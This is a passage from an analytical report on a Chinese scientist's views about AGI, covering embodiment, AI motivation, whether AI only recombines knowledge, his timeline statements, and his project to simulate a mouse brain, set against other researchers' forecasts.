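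His view that robots still have far to go is better supported. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that the biggest bottleneck was weak generalisation, meaning that robots cope badly with situations unlike their training. Shanghai Observer's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026) adds that Unitree was developing a new model to improve its robots' "brains". In *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a review of embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a body), Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026) attribute the difficulty partly to how hard it is to collect good data. Language models could learn from text on the internet, which has no comparable record of how hard to squeeze a cup. They also list adapting quickly from a few examples and making decisions in real time among the unsolved problems.

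China Newsweek gives an evolutionary argument for why AI would learn to reason before it could pick things up. Harder things take longer to evolve, and speech is at most 500,000 years old and writing about 6,000, while it took nearly 3.8 billion years to get from single cells to humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in 1988. The argument explains the pattern quite well, but evolutionary time is only a rough guide to difficulty, because language could not appear until animals had most of the machinery it depends on.

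Others doubt that a model needs a body to understand the world. In *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, the linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025) argues that people have described their sensations and dealings with objects so thoroughly that a model can rebuild an approximate world from text. Using sentences about tables and hunger as examples, Yuan concludes that language models can still lead to AGI. A model could plausibly learn from text that a full cup is heavier than an empty one, but few people could put into words the skill of adjusting a grip within a fraction of a second.

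### Does AI need a drive of its own?

Large models also lack an inner "desire" to keep growing, Liu told China Newsweek. People know they will die, so they instinctively want to leave something of value behind and move civilisation forward. AI learns only because of outside instructions and algorithms. In 2023, however, he had counted an unlimited lifespan among AI's advantages over humans, because civilisation loses geniuses like Einstein when they die.

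Part of this is plainly true, since ordinary use of a language model doesn't change its weights. Microsoft Research's podcast episode *Will machines ever be intelligent?* also contrasts Transformers with a brain that learns continuously. Li Yuannan, one of Liu's doctoral students, gave the magazine a good example of the missing motive, in which an AI's stated frustration didn't affect its behavior. She put the AI through repeated setbacks. It said it was frustrated and didn't want to try again when she asked how it felt, but it kept trying indefinitely if she didn't ask.

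It is less clear that the drive has to come from a fear of death, or from within. Babies explore eagerly years before they understand death. Evolution gave humans their drives, and engineers can do something similar for machines. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) built a game-playing agent and rewarded it for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. With this crude sort of curiosity, it learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, without points to win or instructions about where to go.

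Liu also agrees with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence depends on emotion. He told the magazine that AI lacks emotion and empathy rather than ability, and that it needs them to make safe decisions. His group's 2023 test can't settle whether AI has emotions, because understanding emotions is different from having them.

### Can AI only recombine what people already know?

In July 2026 Liu told Science and Technology Daily (*AI催生的心理、脑与认知科学专业*, 2026) that AI can "for now" innovate only by combining things, while humans can explore the unknown. He was explaining why universities should teach students to create from nothing ("from 0 to 1").

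Less than three months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which rules link pairs of variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. The conjecture is that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which hardly any can. If so, for many practical optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

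Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Many researchers expected the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices to grow roughly as *n*², but another AI-generated proof, from OpenAI, puts the growth at *n* to the power 9/4, according to Andreas Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

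Liu could answer that even a new construction is made of old mathematics, but so is every human proof, and by that definition people only recombine too. If "combining" means something narrower, such as joining known techniques in a way an expert would recognise, then Moshkovitz's judgement is direct evidence against his claim. Liu's "for now" makes the claim defensible as a description of July, but doesn't justify designing a university course around it.

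He had also told China Newsweek that nobody should believe only humans can do research. He pointed to FARS, an automated system that finds its own questions, runs experiments and writes papers. It produced nearly 200 papers in a little over 400 hours, and more than a tenth met the standard for acceptance at a conference or journal. Perhaps he thinks most research is recombination, with the rare original idea as the exception. If so, he could stress that a human, Khot, thought of the Unique Games Conjecture, and that asking a fruitful new question is a different achievement from answering one.

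His better reply is that mathematics doesn't involve interacting with the physical world. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI can make a huge number of attempts and find out with little effort which ones work. A robot learning to handle cups gets slow, noisy feedback and breaks things. Liu told the magazine that the next breakthrough would have to come in dealing with the real world, and the autumn's mathematical results don't contradict that. But the proofs do count against the other half of his argument, that the Transformer's lack of feedback limits how well it can reason.

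## How soon does he expect AGI, and by what route?

Liu has often said that AI will overtake humans, but in his main public statements from 2023 to 2026 he never said when.

### What he has said about timing

His most specific statement on timing was the finger-snap remark to Niu and Wang in September 2023, though he also told them that AGI might still be at its starting point. His later statements are vaguer. The blogger yaojingang, who watched one of his talks in May 2024, noted in *AI and the Future* that AGI would surpass human intelligence "at some point". In March 2025, Liu wrote in Tsinghua University's *Dean's Message* that people were now engineering AGI, but he didn't say how far along they were.

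| Date | Statement | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | With the spark lit, the rest is only an engineering problem | Liu, to Niu and Wang |
| September 2023 | On the scale of civilisation, AGI may be a finger-snap away, with no obstacles left | Liu, to Niu and Wang |
| Some time after ChatGPT's release | AI will very probably surpass humans in every respect | Liu, quoted by China Newsweek in 2026 |
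| May 2024 | AGI will surpass human intelligence "at some point" | yaojingang's notes |
| March 2025 | AGI is "perhaps the first genuinely new form of mind" since consciousness emerged | Liu, in the Dean's Message |

If something is an engineering problem, we know what kind of work remains, but not how much. Physicists achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and engineers built a bomb within three years. The first large thermonuclear explosion was in 1952, but more than seventy years later nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.

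The finger-snap can mean almost any length of time. One second stands for 20 months if we squeeze the 6,000 years since the invention of writing into an hour, and for a century if we squeeze them into a minute. Just before using the image, Liu said that everything is over in a moment on a scale of 3.5 billion years, and on that scale a delay of a thousand years wouldn't matter.

The image was also partly about surprise. Liu thought a poem from the television drama *The Long Season* described humanity's situation perfectly. In it, two people snap their fingers and distant things shatter, while the people nearby don't know it yet. He also told his visitors that people should make predictions about the future even though anyone's might turn out to be absurd.

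Liu predicts that AI will "very probably" surpass humans, but he attaches no date to this forecast.

There are hints that Liu expects AGI fairly soon. The blogger yaojingang's notes include the idea that people look after their health partly to live long enough to see AGI, although the blogger may have added it. In July 2026 Liu told Science and Technology Daily that AI was changing too fast for his department to finish designing its new degree before admitting students, but that remark is about the pace of change and doesn't support a specific date for AGI. He has given many other talks and published a book about AGI in 2025, so he may have named a year elsewhere.

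### Why he expects AI to overtake humans

Liu gave Niu and Wang four reasons, each involving something he thinks is limited in humans and unlimited in AI. The first was computing power. The brain already uses more energy than any other organ, he said, and the body can't support a bigger one, however long evolution continues. Second, the brain can store only so much, and he dismissed the popular belief that most of it lies unused. Third, people die and take their knowledge with them, while a computer's owner can replace broken parts. Finally, he said computers can learn knowledge too complex for humans.

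He expected AI to gain better senses too. Recreational divers can go down only a little over 100 metres, but an AI with the right sensors could experience the sea at 1,000 metres directly. Once AI could act for itself, it could also gather its own knowledge and use it to improve, without depending on what humans had written. Liu concluded that people would have no chance against it. He didn't expect a war, because AI would have no more reason to fight us than we have to fight ants.

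"Unlimited" is an exaggeration, since chips cost money and need electricity. Liu's reasons for studying mice also count against it. According to the China Newsweek profile, artificial neural networks are approaching a bottleneck in both ability and energy use, so he would rather look for a better design than add computing power.

Still, it is a good argument that AI will eventually surpass people. If an AI ever matches a first-rate scientist, its owners can run thousands of copies that don't die of old age. AI could then go quickly from matching people to surpassing them.

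It doesn't help much with the date of the first step. In 2002 engineers could already add processors and storage to a computer, back up its contents and replace its parts. Liu knew this and still thought AI would not surpass humans. He changed his mind because of what networks learned to do, and it's hard to predict when they will learn the rest.

### A digital mouse brain

By 2026 Liu was trying to reach AGI by copying a biological brain. He summed up the project for China Newsweek as "simulate a digital brain of a mouse." He had stopped using magnetic resonance imaging, his method since his doctorate, and moved from studying humans to monkeys and finally to mice. Researchers can watch individual neurons in a mouse, while a typical brain scan measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

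His department finished the laboratory for this in April 2025. It keeps a few dozen mice under dim red light, which they can't see, so they behave as if it were night, when mice are active. A researcher replaces a piece of a mouse's skull with a glass window that lasts three to six months. During that time the mouse lives freely in its box, and the team can put it under a microscope to record its neurons.

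The microscope uses calcium imaging. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers give the neurons a protein that glows when it binds calcium, so each active cell appears as a flickering green dot. The team collects these recordings as the biological basis for the digital brain.

China Newsweek doesn't explain how the group turns recordings into a model. Researchers elsewhere usually give a network the same images the animal saw, adjust it until its units respond as the real neurons did, and then test it on recordings they held back. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for the mouse visual cortex, using neural activity recorded from several mice as they watched natural videos. The trained network predicted how neurons would respond to quite different images, such as moving dots, and needed only a little data to adapt to a new mouse.

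Recordings alone don't establish how neurons are connected. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both, so many different networks can fit the same data. To find the actual connections, researchers have to slice up the brain and trace them under an electron microscope. Recordings also cover only part of a living brain. In 2021 Jeffrey Demas and colleagues recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, less than 2 per cent of the neurons in its brain.

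### How far is it from a worm to a human?

China Newsweek gives the neuron counts for the worm, fly and mouse. The figure for humans comes from KeAi's *Convergence of Brain-Inspired AI and AGI* (2023).

| Animal | Neurons | Times as many as the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Fruit fly | about 150,000 | 500 |
| Mouse | about 74 million | 490 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1,160 |

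The step from fly to mouse is therefore about as big as the step from worm to fly, and the step from mouse to human is more than twice as big as either. The magazine says that a mouse brain is about as much as today's computers can handle. A rough calculation supports this. KeAi says that each human neuron can form up to 10,000 connections. If mouse neurons formed as many, a mouse brain would have at most 740 billion connections. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025, already has more parameters than that, with a trillion. By the same calculation, a human brain could have up to 860 trillion connections.

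Limited knowledge of the brain may be a bigger obstacle than computers. Scientists have had a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring since 1986, but the magazine overstates their progress when it says they have already simulated the worm very completely. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues were still calling for a joint effort to work out how the whole system functions, because a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or even whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. One of the best models comes from the Beijing academy where Liu is a chief scientist. Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food.

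Researchers published a wiring map of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from such a map. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. This is impressive for a model built mostly from wiring, but feeding is only one of a fly's many behaviors.

Work on the mouse brain is still incomplete. By 2025 MICrONS, a large American project, had mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, after recording some 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal. The same year, the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. But they had to infer most of the wiring from statistics, so the simulation represents a typical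 cortex rather than any particular mouse's. China Newsweek reports no finished model from Liu's group and no target date.

Liu also hopes that AI could make people immortal. He suggested to Niu and Wang that people could upload their memories, personality and consciousness into it, with perhaps millions of people in one machine. That would require even more, because it would mean copying a particular person's brain, down to whatever details store that person's memories.

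### Does AGI need this route?

A perfect digital mouse would be only as intelligent as a mouse. It would be valuable for AGI only if researchers learned something about design from it that they could use in larger systems, which is what Liu wants. He believes a single theory of intelligence will explain both brains and machines, just as aerodynamics explains how both birds and aeroplanes fly.

The comparison works partly against him, because aeroplanes don't flap their wings and nobody had to build a mechanical bird first. Liu recalls that critics made this objection when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began in the 1960s and 70s. They said that people who want to fly should study aerodynamics and ignore feathers. China Newsweek says Hinton and others then proved that imitating the brain was the only right way, but they imitated it very loosely. Hinton's networks kept many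 simple units with adjustable connections and left out most of the biology, including nearly everything that Liu now wants to put back. Their success shows that some imitation helps, but not how much more would be useful.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of Liu's academy, uses aeroplanes to argue the opposite. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* (2026), he points out that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was a mature science, and he thinks engineers should build AI first and leave the theory for later. (The Wrights did rely on some science, since they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel.) Huang says that researchers have already found the path to AGI, which is to train Transformers to predict the next token, and that engineering and scale are what matter now. This is close to what Liu said in 2023.

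Huang's evidence is Emu3, a model from the academy that treats text, images and video as sequences of tokens. A version that also predicts a robot's actions did as well as specialised systems on CALVIN, a test of long series of manipulation tasks. This only partly answers Liu's complaint that AI can't deal with the physical world, because CALVIN takes place in a simulator, where nothing breaks and the sensors work reliably. Huang thinks models still lack much of the information they need about physical materials, and wants to train them on scientific measurements as well.

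He also says that AGI already exists to some extent, if it means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as humans do. If it has to be self-aware, he thinks it doesn't exist yet or that the question is still open. The Chinese term is ambiguous, so he and Huang could agree about every existing system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A translator's note to Yuan Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025) explains that 通用人工智能, the usual translation of AGI, can also mean "general purpose AI", and that Chinese writers usually mean something broadly capable rather than something like a human mind. Liu expects more than broad capability, since he describes AGI as a new species and a new form of mind.

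Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has views closer to Liu's. Yuan reports that Zhu calls it a misconception that large models, big data and enough computing power will produce general AI. He wants systems that learn from little data, notice for themselves what needs doing and act on their own values, which resembles Liu's demand for an inner drive. But Zhu proposes to model the mind, using tests inspired by those for infants' development, rather than copy the brain's neurons. So even if Liu is right that bigger Transformers won't be enough, AGI might not require copying a mouse's brain.

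The best argument for Liu's project is that brains are the only systems known to combine general intelligence with skilled movement, and a human brain does it on about 20 watts. Copying them could save researchers a long search. But the search isn't hopeless without them, since language models have come far while borrowing little from biology.

### Forecasts with dates

Other researchers do give years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) gave about a 20 per cent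 chance that AI will improve explosively and outdo every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Events can count against forecasts like these. If 2028 begins without anything like minimal AGI, people will have some reason to trust Legg's judgement less. A forecast of "a finger-snap" gives no date, so nothing that happens in 2028 could count against it.

A forecast can also be based on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before an AI fails at it more than half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the task length was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, AI would reach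 a working month, about 167 hours, after 2.6 more doublings, in late summer 2027.

But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Liu could accept these numbers and still say that AI has only become better at olympiad problems. Estimating when AGI as he understands it will arrive would require a similar curve for robots in unfamiliar kitchens.
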